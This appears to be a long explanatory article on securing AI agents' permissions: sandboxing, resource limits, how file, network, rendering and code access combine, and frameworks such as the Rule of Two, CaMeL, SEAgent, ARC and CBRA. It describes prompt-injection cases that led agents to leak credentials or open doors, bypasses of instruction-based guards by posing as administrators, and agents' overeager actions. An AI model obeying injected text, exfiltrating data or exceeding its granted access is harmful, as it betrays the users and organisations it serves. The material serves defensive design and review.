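Anthropic also moved local tool servers to the host. Inside the virtual machine they were harder to inspect, updates to the machine could break them, and those that needed another local program, such as a database, didn't work. Anthropic now treats them like any software a user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. Moving the servers weakens isolation more than moving the loop did, because a tool server can act on the computer at the model's request. If the analyst installed a server that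 edits files anywhere on the disk, the virtual machine would no longer confine Claude to the connected folder.

Isolation caused a different problem for companies that use endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. Cowork's virtual machine appears to this software as a single process, and the software can't inspect what happens inside. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs, which can show which files a script changed, but only after the script has finished. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

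Running the monitoring software inside the virtual machine would restore some visibility, though code that gained full control there could interfere with it. On Linux, processes in an ordinary container remain visible to the host because they use its kernel. A company may therefore have to choose between a stronger barrier and better monitoring. Logs may be enough for code with access to little of value. But a company legally required to monitor its computers continuously may not be able to use the product.

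### Limits on time, memory and processes

Code can do damage without accessing any forbidden files. A faulty loop can fill the computer's memory or start so many processes that nothing else can run. Anthropic's example container limits code to 2 gigabytes of memory, two processors and 100 processes. Its temporary storage has a fixed size and disappears when the container stops.

Code execution needs a limit on the number of processes as well as on the memory each one can use. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes experiments in which programs written by Codex occasionally requested enormous amounts of memory. The researchers capped each process at about 5.7 gibibytes on a machine with 64 gibibytes. The cap stops a single runaway program, but eleven processes at the cap would use almost all the memory.

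Memory limits are hard to choose because agents use little memory most of the time but briefly need a great deal, for a second or two. In one of Zheng and colleagues' runs, average use was 264 megabytes and the peak was 4,060, about 15 times the average. A limit near the average would kill the test that caused the peak, and the agent might lose its work so far. Setting the limit near the peak does no harm on the analyst's own computer, since a cap doesn't reserve memory. But on a shared server with 128 gigabytes, an operator who sets aside 2 to 4 gigabytes for every agent can run only 32 to 64 of them. Zheng and colleagues propose a separate limit for each tool call, so that one large test doesn't set the limit for the whole task.

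Time limits need similar slack. The same task took 222, 259 and 402 seconds in three runs because the model solved it differently each time. A limit on each command is easier to set than one on the whole task, since a chart script that runs for ten minutes has almost certainly gone wrong. WebAssembly runtimes can stop a program by counting its instructions, which is precise but slows the program down, or by checking at intervals whether it should stop, which slows it less.

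Some resource limits are also inexact. Khan limited containers to half a processor but measured average use of 61 per cent on a server with a solid-state disk and 72 per cent on a Mac, where use varied widely. Sandlock's memory limit relies on its supervisor counting the memory a program requests. Wang and Zheng consider this adequate for accidental overuse, but recommend cgroups, the kernel's own accounting, for code that deliberately tries to exhaust memory.

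### Discarding the environment

An environment that stays in use collects downloaded packages, old scripts, saved logins and files from earlier projects. An attacker who takes over the agent gets all of them, including those the current task doesn't need. NVIDIA recommends either creating a new environment for each task or command, or rebuilding a longer-lived one on a schedule, such as weekly. Anthropic's *Hosting the Agent SDK* describes a new container for each task, destroyed on completion, as the best pattern for one-off work.

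Using a new environment each time means repeating the setup. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, starting the container and the agent took 31 to 48 per cent of the total time, even with the images already downloaded. People who have to wait that long will be tempted to keep using old environments.

A snapshot, a saved copy of an environment that is ready to run, shortens the wait. Sivaraman and colleagues' system keeps several snapshots with common Python packages already in memory, copies the most suitable one for each script and destroys the copy afterwards. Restoring a single package this way took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds, compared with 1.0 to 2.8 seconds for loading it from disk in compiled form. Agents in 31 per cent of the sessions studied needed new packages after their first step, which limits how well their needs can be predicted. Every copy contains everything in the snapshot, so the operator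 should make the snapshot before the agent reads any untrusted text and replace it when a package is found to have a flaw.

Discarding an environment doesn't undo changes to folders that the user connected to it. The report assistant could start each month with a new container and lose its scripts, downloads and temporary files when the container is discarded, but the output folder would remain, along with anything a bad script had put there.

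## How separate permissions combine

Android gives each phone app its own permissions, and one app can't normally use another's. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around this. In a colluding attack, one app reads the user's Gmail credentials and passes them to a second app, which has internet access and sends them out. Neither app could do this alone. In a confused deputy attack, an app with no permission to read the phone's location gets it through the system's settings app, which has that permission.

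Permissions combine more easily in an AI application than in other software, because a single model can use all of them in one session. Two reviewers might each check only one permission. One might approve file access because the files stay on the computer, and the other might approve network access because the application only fetches public figures. Together, the two permissions let the application send the files out. An application's effective permission is everything it can do with all its permissions combined.

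### A procedure for finding effective permission

A reviewer can work out effective permission on paper:

1. List every grant: files, servers, displayed output, code execution and credentials. Include the components that run outside the sandbox, and note who can read the application's output.
2. Apply the rules below to the list.
3. Add each result to the list as if someone had granted it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full pass adds nothing new.

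| Rule | If the application can | And | Then it can also |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Read a file | It has any outward channel | Send the file to whoever receives that channel |
| Execution | Write to a file | Another program runs that file | Run code with the other program's rights |
| Inheritance | Run code in an environment | The environment has files, connections or credentials | Use all of them |
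| Impersonation | Read a credential | It can reach the service that accepts it | Act there in the owner's name |
| Delegation | Give orders to another program | That program has wider rights | Use those rights |
| Instruction | Write text | A model later reads the text | Influence what that model does with its own permissions |

Suppose a coding assistant can read and write files in a project folder but has no command tool and no network access. A separate build server runs the project's build script automatically. The server has internet access and a key for publishing the finished product.

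- *First pass.* The assistant can change the build script, and the server runs it. By the execution rule, the assistant can run code on the server.
- *Second pass.* By the inheritance rule, that code can use the server's internet access and its publishing key.
- *Third pass.* The disclosure rule now lets the project's files leave, and the impersonation rule lets the assistant publish an altered product.
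- *Fourth pass.* Nothing new appears, and the procedure ends.

This assistant has network access that nobody granted it. The simplest fix is to make the build script read-only for the assistant. NVIDIA similarly advises never connecting a writable folder to a place from which a program will later run files. Its red team often found that ordinary tools for reading and writing files could be used to run code in unexpected ways, including through the configuration files discussed under file access.

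The procedure ends if the number of possible permissions is finite, because every pass except the last adds at least one. The order of the rules doesn't affect the result, because they only add to the list. Let *G* be the set of original grants, and let *F*(*X*) be the set *X* together with everything the rules produce from it. Effective permission is the smallest set *E* that contains *G* and satisfies *F*(*E*) = *E*.

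The result depends on the list and the rules, and these six rules won't cover every case. The procedure also ignores probability and speed, so a channel that leaks three bits at a time counts the same as an open connection. It is therefore more useful for deciding which permissions to separate than for judging how serious a risk is.

### The report assistant under four settings

How many of the report assistant's 13 sensitive files could reach an outsider depends on which channels are open. The count rests on these assumptions:

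- The model follows an injected instruction from one of the web pages it reads, whatever the setting. With no outward channel, the page comes from a copy that someone saved earlier.
- In the first three settings, code runs in a sandbox with the same file and network limits as the assistant's other tools. With all access, it runs in the analyst's own account.
- Where the network is open, the assistant can send data to at least one server that the attacker can read. Where rendering is open, the browser loads images from any server.
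- The attacker has enough time to extract every readable file.

| Setting | All 400 files readable, only the analyst sees replies | All 400 files readable, an outsider sees replies | The 13 files blocked, only the analyst sees replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outward channel | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Network only | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Rendering only | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| All access | 13 | 13 | 13 |

*R* is the set of files the assistant can read, and *S* is the set of sensitive files. The number of files exposed is |*R* ∩ *S*|, the number in both sets, if at least one channel is open, and zero otherwise. Closing the network while still allowing outside images therefore protects none of the 13 files, because an image request can send data out.

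Blocking the sensitive files works with either channel open, but not with all access, because code then runs in the analyst's account and can open the files even if the assistant's own file tools can't. Moving the files to another folder in the same account wouldn't help.

The middle column includes the chat reply as an outward channel. NVIDIA's testers used it to get secrets out despite limits on outgoing traffic. It is easy to overlook because showing replies is the purpose of a chat application. NVIDIA also found several agents that held individual users' credentials but answered any authorised user on the internal network. A reply from such an agent could therefore give one user information obtained with another's credentials. NVIDIA recommends restricting who can talk to an agent and matching its permissions to those of the person asking.

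Even when only the analyst sees the replies, the analyst may forward the finished report by ordinary email. If an injected instruction had put customers' details in an appendix, the recipients would get those details too.

An attacker who gets the API key can also use the paid service from another computer, where none of the assistant's limits apply. With network access limited to the two statistics sites, the assistant itself couldn't have used the key.

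### One pasted prompt, two boundaries

The disclosure rule also explains the result of Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, in which an employee was tricked into pasting a prompt that made Claude Code send out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The leak required both permission to read the credentials folder and an open network connection. Removing either would have stopped it, but Anthropic recommends limiting both.

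Limiting file access keeps the credentials out of the model's input, so they can't leak through any open channel. But the limit covers only the files that somebody thought to exclude. A coding agent has to read its project's source code, so the same prompt could have targeted that instead.

File permissions and limits on outgoing traffic each cover much of what the other misses. A traffic limit applies to every file, including those nobody thought about. But some destinations have to stay open, and in Cowork's case, files left through one of them. A traffic limit also may not stop an agent from misusing credentials without disclosing them. For example, if the policy permits connections to the cloud provider, the agent could delete the employee's servers without sending the attacker anything.

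When Anthropic repeated the prompt, it succeeded 24 times, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 80 to 99 per cent for that prompt's success rate. This is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed in general, because the researcher wrote a single prompt for a single company and presumably wanted it to work. The researcher also deceived only one employee, so the exercise doesn't show how many would paste such a prompt. It does show that the permissions allowed the leak, though one success would have been enough to establish that.

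Anthropic says that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same thing. It didn't test any contractors, but the comparison is reasonable because a contractor has little reason to question one of an employer's setup steps. Training a model to be more suspicious of its own user would also make it worse at ordinary work.

After the exercise, Anthropic staff shared the working prompt in Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. By the instruction rule, anyone who can post there can send text to those agents. Anthropic added a marker string to the thread so it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

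Such leaks are also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic warns that when a malicious tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. A monitor that checks each action's permission separately finds nothing wrong, because every action was permitted.

### The lethal trifecta

Most users won't work through a table of rules when they connect a new tool. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives them a shorter test. An attacker can steal data from an agent that combines three things:

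- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally

Private data and external communication are the two conditions of the disclosure rule. Untrusted content gives an attacker a way to tell the model what to send.

One tool can provide more than one of the three. A tool that reads email gives access to private data and also lets any stranger send text to the model. GitHub's official MCP server provided all three because it could read issues that strangers had filed in public projects, read private projects, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that could carry private data out.

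Willison lists 14 earlier cases from April 2023 to February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outward channel. But a vendor can fix only its own product. A user who connects one company's email tool to another's browsing tool creates a combination that neither company may have tested, and MCP makes such combinations easy. Willison advises these users to avoid combining all three capabilities.

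Willison doesn't trust filters that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, and later research supports him. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by 14 researchers including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (persuading a model to break its own rules). Willison (2025) summarises the results in *New prompt injection papers*. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. When attackers could adapt to the defence, more than 90 per cent of attacks succeeded against most of the defences, and 71 per cent succeeded against the best one. Participants in a 500-person competition defeated all 12.

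### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a rule for developers and extends it from stealing data to changing things. Meta names three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have no more than two of these in a session until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. A new session starts with an empty context, so text from the old one can't influence it. If a task needs all three in one session, the agent needs human supervision or some other reliable check.

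Meta gives three hypothetical agents, each of which gives up a different property:

| Agent | Keeps | What limits the remaining property |
|---|---|---|
| Public travel assistant | A and B | The user confirms every booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses that trusted sources returned |
| Web research assistant | A and C | The browser runs in a sandbox without saved logins, and the agent gets little private data beyond the request |
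| Internal coding agent | B and C | A filter admits data according to who wrote it, and people review material that the filter wrongly excludes |

The travel assistant's limit on addresses is useful because the model can put anything it has read into an address it composes, but can convey very little by selecting one.

An agent's combination of permissions can also change during a session. Meta describes an agent that first browses the web without access to internal systems, then loses the ability to communicate when it gains that access. The switch has to be one-way because the text from the web is still in the model's context. The report assistant could likewise fetch the month's figures without access to the analyst's folder. The harness would then block the network and outside images before opening the folder.

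The rule is harder to apply to an email assistant, which reads messages from strangers, can access the whole inbox and sends replies. Meta suggests processing mail only from trusted senders, or sending only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The first option prevents the assistant from handling most new correspondence. The second depends on people reading the drafts, and Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly, as most of Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands.

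### Is changing things harmful without private data?

Willison welcomed Meta's inclusion of state changes, because the trifecta covers only the theft of data. But he noticed that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrusted input with the ability to change state. This is a problem because an agent that follows a stranger's instructions and can change things may do harm even if it has no private data to leak. Willison pointed out that an exception for that pair would complicate the rule.

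Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system, private or not. An agent without B can freely change and communicate with systems, but only those that don't matter to the user's security, such as a sandbox cut off from production. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" on the diagram.

The reply answers the objection but makes property B harder to judge. A developer has to consider what depends on the things an agent can change, as well as what it can read. Suppose the analyst removes the 13 sensitive files and cuts every outward channel. An injected instruction could still put a false sales figure into the monthly report. If managers set budgets from that report, the output folder is arguably a sensitive system, and the assistant has all three properties again.

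Most agents worth running change something that somebody relies on. Once B includes all such things, a developer usually has to choose between keeping untrusted text away from the agent and having someone check its work. This is still useful advice, but it gives developers less flexibility than choosing any two of the three. For the report assistant, the check could be a short program that compares the figures in the finished report with those on the statistics sites.

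The rule also covers only prompt injection. An internal coding agent with properties B and C satisfies it but could still delete a production database by mistake. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule doesn't solve, and describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

### Removing the outward channels together

Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT is built around property C. OpenAI launched it on 13 February 2026 for organisations on its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the mode began rolling out to personal and self-serve business accounts on 4 June. OpenAI still offers it, but availability depends on the account, the workspace and the administrator's settings.

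One switch closes or narrows several channels, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Uses stored copies of pages only |
| Images in replies | ChatGPT may not show them or fetch them from the web |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Users can't let it use the network |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off; ChatGPT can still use files that the user uploads |

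Closing these channels together avoids the mistake in the report assistant's table, where leaving one channel open exposed as many files as leaving two open. The mode doesn't keep out injected instructions in stored web pages or uploaded files, and these may still make the answer wrong.

Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, so an executive who also uses Codex needs separate limits there. It also leaves conversation sharing unchanged. In company-managed workspaces, connected apps stay on unless an administrator disables them. OpenAI warns that data may still leave through enabled apps or "unforeseen combinations of capabilities".

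OpenAI tells administrators that a write action in a trusted app is acceptable, with caution, if only trusted people can see what it changes, and advises against enabling the action if they can't be sure of that. A comment in a shared document, for example, can carry data out to an attacker who can open the document. Reading from a trusted app sends out less data, but it gives an attacker more to steal through any outward channel that remains.

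In managed workspaces, a Lockdown Mode role overrides any other role that would grant a blocked feature, which prevents grants from combining unnoticed. Users of personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat, which is convenient when they need live search, but they may not know what the chat already contains.

The mode makes the product much less capable, and OpenAI says most users don't need it. The announcement doesn't include attack success rates with and without the mode. The case for it rests on its design, because a feature that is off can't send anything, however persuasive the injected text is.

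### Permissions that depend on where data came from

Lockdown Mode blocks a live web search even when the chat contains nothing private. A more selective rule would let the application use the web until it has read something confidential, or let it send a message only if the recipient's address came from the user. Enforcing such rules requires information-flow control, in which software records where each piece of data came from and keeps that record with the data as it moves.

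**CaMeL**, which researchers at Google DeepMind and other institutions published in 2025, divides the work between two models. Suppose the analyst asks for a chart of the March figures from a statistics site and wants it sent to a manager.

1. A privileged model receives only the analyst's request and writes a short program: fetch the page, extract the figures, draw the chart, send it to the manager.
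2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the web page and returns the figures.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It attaches a record to each value, stating where the value came from and who may receive it. (CaMeL calls these records capabilities, a use related to Hardy's.)
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the records against a policy.

An injected instruction on the page can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never received the page. The instruction can still make the quarantined model return false figures. If the program had taken the recipient's address from the page, the interpreter could detect this and block the message.

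On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected system. Someone also has to write the policies, and some tasks don't fit the design. In Progent's example of an emailed to-do list, nobody can write the whole program before reading the email.

**FIDES**, from Microsoft researchers, uses a single planning model and gives all data an integrity label, which records whether the data is trustworthy, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several pieces of data takes the strictest of their labels. A policy can then require, for instance, that only trusted data influence a payment, or that a message go only to people who may read everything in it.

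If the planner read every tool result directly, one untrusted page would make everything after it untrusted, and the agent could do little else. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables that the planner can pass to tools without seeing their contents. When the planner needs a fact from one, an isolated model can extract it in a restricted form, such as yes or no. An attacker can still make that answer wrong but can hardly use it to pass an instruction to the planner. FIDES was also tested on AgentDojo. Compared with CaMeL, it lets the planner adapt its next step to what it finds, as long as the labels permit the step.

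**SEAgent**, which Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, applies mandatory access control, meaning rules set for the whole system that individual users and programs can't loosen. An administrator labels each agent, tool and document database. SEAgent builds a graph of how information has moved between them and checks the information's path against its policies before an action runs. It can allow the action, block it or ask the user. It also follows paths across several rounds of conversation and between agents.

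One test environment was a smart home where guests could leave messages for the owner but had no right to open the front door. The assistant handled both the messages and the door. A guest's instruction could get the door opened even with SecAlign, a defence that trains the model to resist injection. A rule in a system like SEAgent could forbid any path from a guest's message to the door controls, whatever the message contains.

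Ji and colleagues measured protection on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another collection of injection attacks, and used two other benchmarks for ordinary tasks:

| | SEAgent | IsolateGPT, an earlier defence |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 0% in the benchmarked attack types | Their case study found it open to attack through poisoned documents |
| Tasks lost, compared with an unprotected agent | About none | Up to 34% |
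| Harmless actions wrongly flagged | Very few in most scenarios | Up to 20% in tasks with several tools |

In tests with several agents, SEAgent even raised the share of goals achieved by up to 10.7 per cent.

The developers produced these results themselves, using prepared attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* showed that such scores can mean little for defences that rely on a model's judgement. A fixed rule about paths should hold up better, because cleverer wording doesn't change where a message came from. The rule fails when somebody labels a tool wrongly or leaves a path out of the policy, and a benchmark whose tools the researchers labelled themselves won't reveal many such errors.

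SEAgent also rests on assumptions that many deployments don't meet. Ji and colleagues assume that all tools come from a trusted supplier, which excludes most of the MCP servers that users find for themselves. They also assume that an agent exceeds its task only when hostile text causes it to. Anthropic has recorded overeager actions that contradict this, and SEAgent may not flag a path that contains no untrusted data, even when the agent has misunderstood its user.

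Labels must also stay attached to data at every handover. Some applications give untrusted pages to a sub-agent, which returns structured facts to the main agent. This can keep injected text away from the agent with the wider permissions. But Anthropic warns that developers may trust a sub-agent's output more than a raw tool result because it came from their own system. An attacker who influences the sub-agent then has a more trusted route to the main agent than the web page provided.

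## Security reviews organised by permission

Someone has to decide what an application may access before people start using it. Even a policy like SEAgent's depends on how well an administrator labels each tool. A reviewer can organise these decisions by permission in a written record, with one row for each kind of access and a last row for their combination.

An agent's purpose depends on what its users ask for, so the review has to start from the jobs the organisation wants done.

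### The steps of a review

1. *List the access requested.* Include what the harness, the tool servers and the viewer's browser can do, and who may give the application instructions.
2. *Ask which function needs it.* If nobody can name one, drop the request.
3. *Narrow the scope.* Reduce the resources, the actions and the period to what that function uses.
4. *Name the enforcement point.* This is the software that refuses an action outside the scope.
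5. *Estimate the blast radius.* Count files, people and systems where possible.
6. *Test the boundary.* Try actions that the scope forbids.
7. *Record the remaining risk and its owner.* The owner is a named person who accepts the risk and can withdraw the permission.
8. *Say which change reopens the review.*

The fourth step catches the common mistake of relying on the model's instructions to enforce a permission. NVIDIA says the most common mitigation its red team finds is a standing instruction telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model as judge. The team got past such guards on several systems, for example by posing as administrators. A row is unfinished if its only entry under "enforcement point" is the model's instructions, because nothing then enforces the permission.

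In the sixth step, the reviewer should test a permitted action alongside each forbidden one, because a failed connection proves little about the permission if the network was down at the time.

### The record for the report assistant

Suppose the analyst's company reviews the report assistant. The analyst first asked for it to run with full rights. The reviewer splits the work into two phases. In the first, a setup script fetches the month's figures. In the second, the assistant works on the analyst's files in a virtual machine with no network connection. (The harness, which runs outside the virtual machine, still calls the model.)

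| Access | What the analyst asked for, and what the report needs | Narrowed scope | Enforcement point |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | The whole account; the report needs past notes and a place to save | Read the 387 ordinary files; create and change files in one output folder | The virtual machine, which mounts only these two folders |
| Network | Any server; the report needs figures from two sites | The setup script may fetch from the two sites; the assistant works offline | An egress proxy during setup, then the missing network connection |
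| Rendering | Web pages with outside images and scripts; the report needs tables and charts | Charts in an isolated frame with no outside domains; no outside images in the chat; link addresses in full | The analyst's browser, under rules that the chat application sets |
| Code execution | Any program in the analyst's account; the charts need Python | Python in a new virtual machine each month, with limits on memory and time | The hypervisor and the machine's resource limits |
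| Combination | All of the above in one session | The folders open only after the network has closed; only the analyst sees replies | The harness, which controls the order of the phases |

The other half of the record covers what could still go wrong:

| Access | Blast radius | Test | Remaining risk and owner | What reopens the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File | Disclosure of 387 notes; damage to one month's report | Opening a note should work; changing it, or opening a customer file, should fail | Someone may save new customer data among the notes. Owner: the analyst | Another folder, or sensitive data in this one |
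| Network | The sites' operators receive the addresses requested | During setup, a listed site should answer and an unlisted one shouldn't; afterwards neither should | A site may publish false figures or an injected instruction. Owner: the analyst | A third site, a login, or live access during the work |
| Rendering | Anything in the reply, if the analyst follows a link that contains it | A chart should appear; an image from the company's own unlisted test server shouldn't | The analyst may follow a misleading link. Owner: the chat application's administrator | Any outside domain, or a page from another supplier |
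| Code execution | Everything in the two mounted folders | A chart script should run; a script that opens a host file or exceeds its memory should fail | The hypervisor may have a flaw. Owner: the IT administrator | A credential inside the machine, or a late security update |
| Combination | False figures or private notes in a report that other people receive | With a harmless test instruction in a fetched page and a marker word in a test note, no outside server should receive the marker | A wrong figure may reach the managers. Owner: the analyst's manager | A new tool, a new reader of the replies, or automatic sending |

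The second step removes the most access. No function needs the 13 sensitive files, so the reviewer has the analyst move them out before anyone discusses a rule to protect them.

The risk of a false figure in the report remains in the combined row. No permission setting prevents this, since the assistant has to read the figures and write the report. The manager who owns the risk could ask for the comparison program described earlier. That program would need its own network access, so it should run as a separate component without access to the notes.

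By design, the record also allows any outside company that runs the model to receive every note the assistant reads. The analyst has to accept this disclosure or do without the assistant.

### ARC, a review by capability

The published scheme closest to this record is the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes the framework. Its unit of review is the capability, an action that a system can carry out by itself with its tools and resources. A capability is close to a permission, but the list also includes planning, conversation and business transactions.

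Khoo and colleagues have separate entries for code execution, internet access, and file and data management, but none for rendering. The file entry doesn't separate reading files from changing them. One of the paper's examples shows why rendering needs an entry. Vibe Coder, an invented product, builds web apps for people who can't program and shows them a preview of the result. The paper lists seven capabilities for it, but none covers what the displayed page could do in the user's browser.

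A review under ARC works from a register of known risks. Each risk has a source (a component, a design choice or a capability), a failure mode and a resulting harm. The organisation rates each risk's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and drops any risk scoring below its minimum on either scale. The remaining risks come with recommended controls in three levels, from compulsory to best practice.

For a hypothetical web research agent, 38 risks applied. The company set minimum scores of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which left 10 risks and 17 controls. One remaining risk was prompt injection from a malicious website, which scored 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. Vibe Coder, a coding tool, began with 48 risks and kept 25. Its company used a lower likelihood minimum of 3, so the two results don't measure how much more dangerous the coding tool is.

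Separate minimums for impact and likelihood can exempt risks that are severe but unlikely. Under the first company's settings, a risk with the worst possible impact and a likelihood of 2 would need no specific mitigation, while one with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4 would. An organisation that is concerned about rare disasters should add an exception for the highest impact rating.

On its project website, GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (ARC) separates baseline risks, which apply to every agent, from those that come with a particular capability, so an organisation can give a simple agent a shorter review. According to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*, the national framework refers readers to ARC for sample controls. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) describes another scheme that first profiles what the agent can do, then matches each capability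 to risks in a public catalogue of AI risks.

### CBRA, a single score for each system

Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) reviews a whole AI system or a vendor's service. The Alliance is an industry association, and its scheme multiplies four scores:

*Risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact*

Criticality is how much the organisation depends on the system, and autonomy is how far the system acts without approval. Permission covers everything the system can read, write, execute or delegate. Impact is the worst plausible harm from one failure. The formula leaves out likelihood, so CBRA, unlike ARC, does not discount a severe risk for being rare.

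One permission score covers all kinds of access. A middle score can mean either limited writing or reading sensitive data, so two very different applications can receive the same number. On the three-point scale that CBRA's examples use, the report assistant might score 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 with the analyst's full rights and 2 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 8 in the narrowed version. Leaving the 13 sensitive files in the mounted folder would have raised only the narrowed version's impact score. Its permission score would still be 2, because it can write to the output folder either way. The Alliance does tell reviewers to keep the four separate scores as well as the product.

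The publication also describes a five-point scale in its text but uses a three-point scale in its scoring table. In one example, an agent that can change access rules in a live system scores 3, 2, 3 and 3, which multiply to 54, but the printed result is 48. No four scores from 1 to 3 multiply to 48. An organisation has to choose one scale before it compares vendors.

The score looks more precise than it is. Reducing the permission rating from 3 to 1 always cuts the score by two-thirds because the ratings are multiplied, but nobody has measured whether the expected damage falls by as much. The score works better for ranking applications than for deciding whether one is safe enough.

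CBRA sorts systems into low, medium and high risk and assigns more controls at each higher level, drawn from the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that version 1.1 of the matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, so a small company will need the risk levels to narrow down which controls to apply.

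### OWASP, NIST and the national agencies

OWASP, a community project for software security, organises its security guidance by threat. Its Top 10 for agentic applications came out on 9 December 2025. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduce it as a response to systems that now plan and act by themselves. The threats include hijacking an agent's behaviour, misusing its tools, and abusing identities and privileges (OWASP, 2025). Each can involve any of the four kinds of access. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes a principle of "least agency", under which an agent gets only as much autonomy as a bounded task needs. This adds to least privilege, because two agents with the same permissions can differ in how much they do before anyone checks.

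NIST, the US standards institute, organises its reviews by security control. Its catalogue, SP 800-53, lists controls for any information system. An overlay selects some of these controls and adapts them for a particular use. The current page for NIST's AI overlay project is titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Older documents still use the name COSAiS.

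NIST has not finished an overlay for agents. Its page lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed uses, but offers only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, such as software that screens job applications. The outline puts the agent volume last in the planned series, which NIST (2026) expects to finish in 2027 if it has the resources.

The outline indicates that NIST assumes an organisation already has the standard controls for a system of moderate impact, then adds or adapts controls for AI. It doesn't calculate a risk score. The draft list has separate controls for least privilege, preventing exfiltration, isolating processes and filtering output, which roughly match the four kinds of access. But NIST chose them for predictive AI, and an overlay for agents may differ. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* defines agents by their ability to decide and act with limited supervision,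 not by the access they hold.

On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on agentic AI (CISA, 2026). According to NCSC-NZ's *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services*, the guidance considers an organisation's whole deployment, including risks from components, integrations and later use as well as from an agent's behaviour. Reinhardt counts five categories of risk in the guidance (*Five Eyes intel agencies publish first joint agentic AI security guide*).

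TechInformed reports that its main advice on access is that organisations shouldn't give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They should begin with low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* adds that security controls should be in place from the start. This is sensible advice for a manager deciding where to try an agent first, but a reviewer still needs something like the record above to decide what "broad" means for a given folder.

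| Scheme | Unit of review | How it scores | Separate treatment of the four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khoo and colleagues (ARC) | Capability | Impact and likelihood, each from 1 to 5, with a minimum for both | File, network and code; not rendering |
| Cloud Security Alliance (CBRA) | System or vendor | Product of four scores | No; one permission score |
| OWASP | Threat | A ranked list, not a score for each application | No; a threat can involve several kinds |
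| NIST | Control for a given use | Selects controls above a moderate-impact baseline | Partly, through separate controls; agent volume unfinished |
| NCSC-NZ and partners | Whole deployment | Risk categories and staged adoption | Organised by type of risk |

ARC is the best starting point for a review by permission. An organisation that adopts it should add a capability for rendering and split file access into reading, creating, changing and deleting.

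### What NVIDIA's assessments found

NVIDIA's red team assessed agents for six months, from simple coding tools to assistants that run continuously. Where an agent proved exploitable, the team typically found the same four failures. They don't correspond neatly to the four kinds of access:

| Failure | Where it belongs in a permission record |
|---|---|
| Anyone on the internal network could use the agent | The combined row, under who may give instructions |
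| Tools allowed arbitrary code to run | Code execution, and file access where another program runs what the agent writes |
| Nothing limited outgoing traffic | Network |
| The agent could read secrets in plain text | File access and code execution |

NVIDIA calls missing access control the most common failure and puts fixing it first in a rough ranking of controls. The sandbox is second, followed by limits on outgoing traffic and removing secrets from the agent's reach. Using a recent model is last. A review that covered only files, networks, rendering and code would miss access control, so the first step also includes checking who may give the application instructions.

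The four do not include rendering, although NVIDIA's earlier assessments put active content among the three most significant findings. The difference may come from the sample, since most of these agents worked through chat services. The testers may also have had easier ways to attack them.

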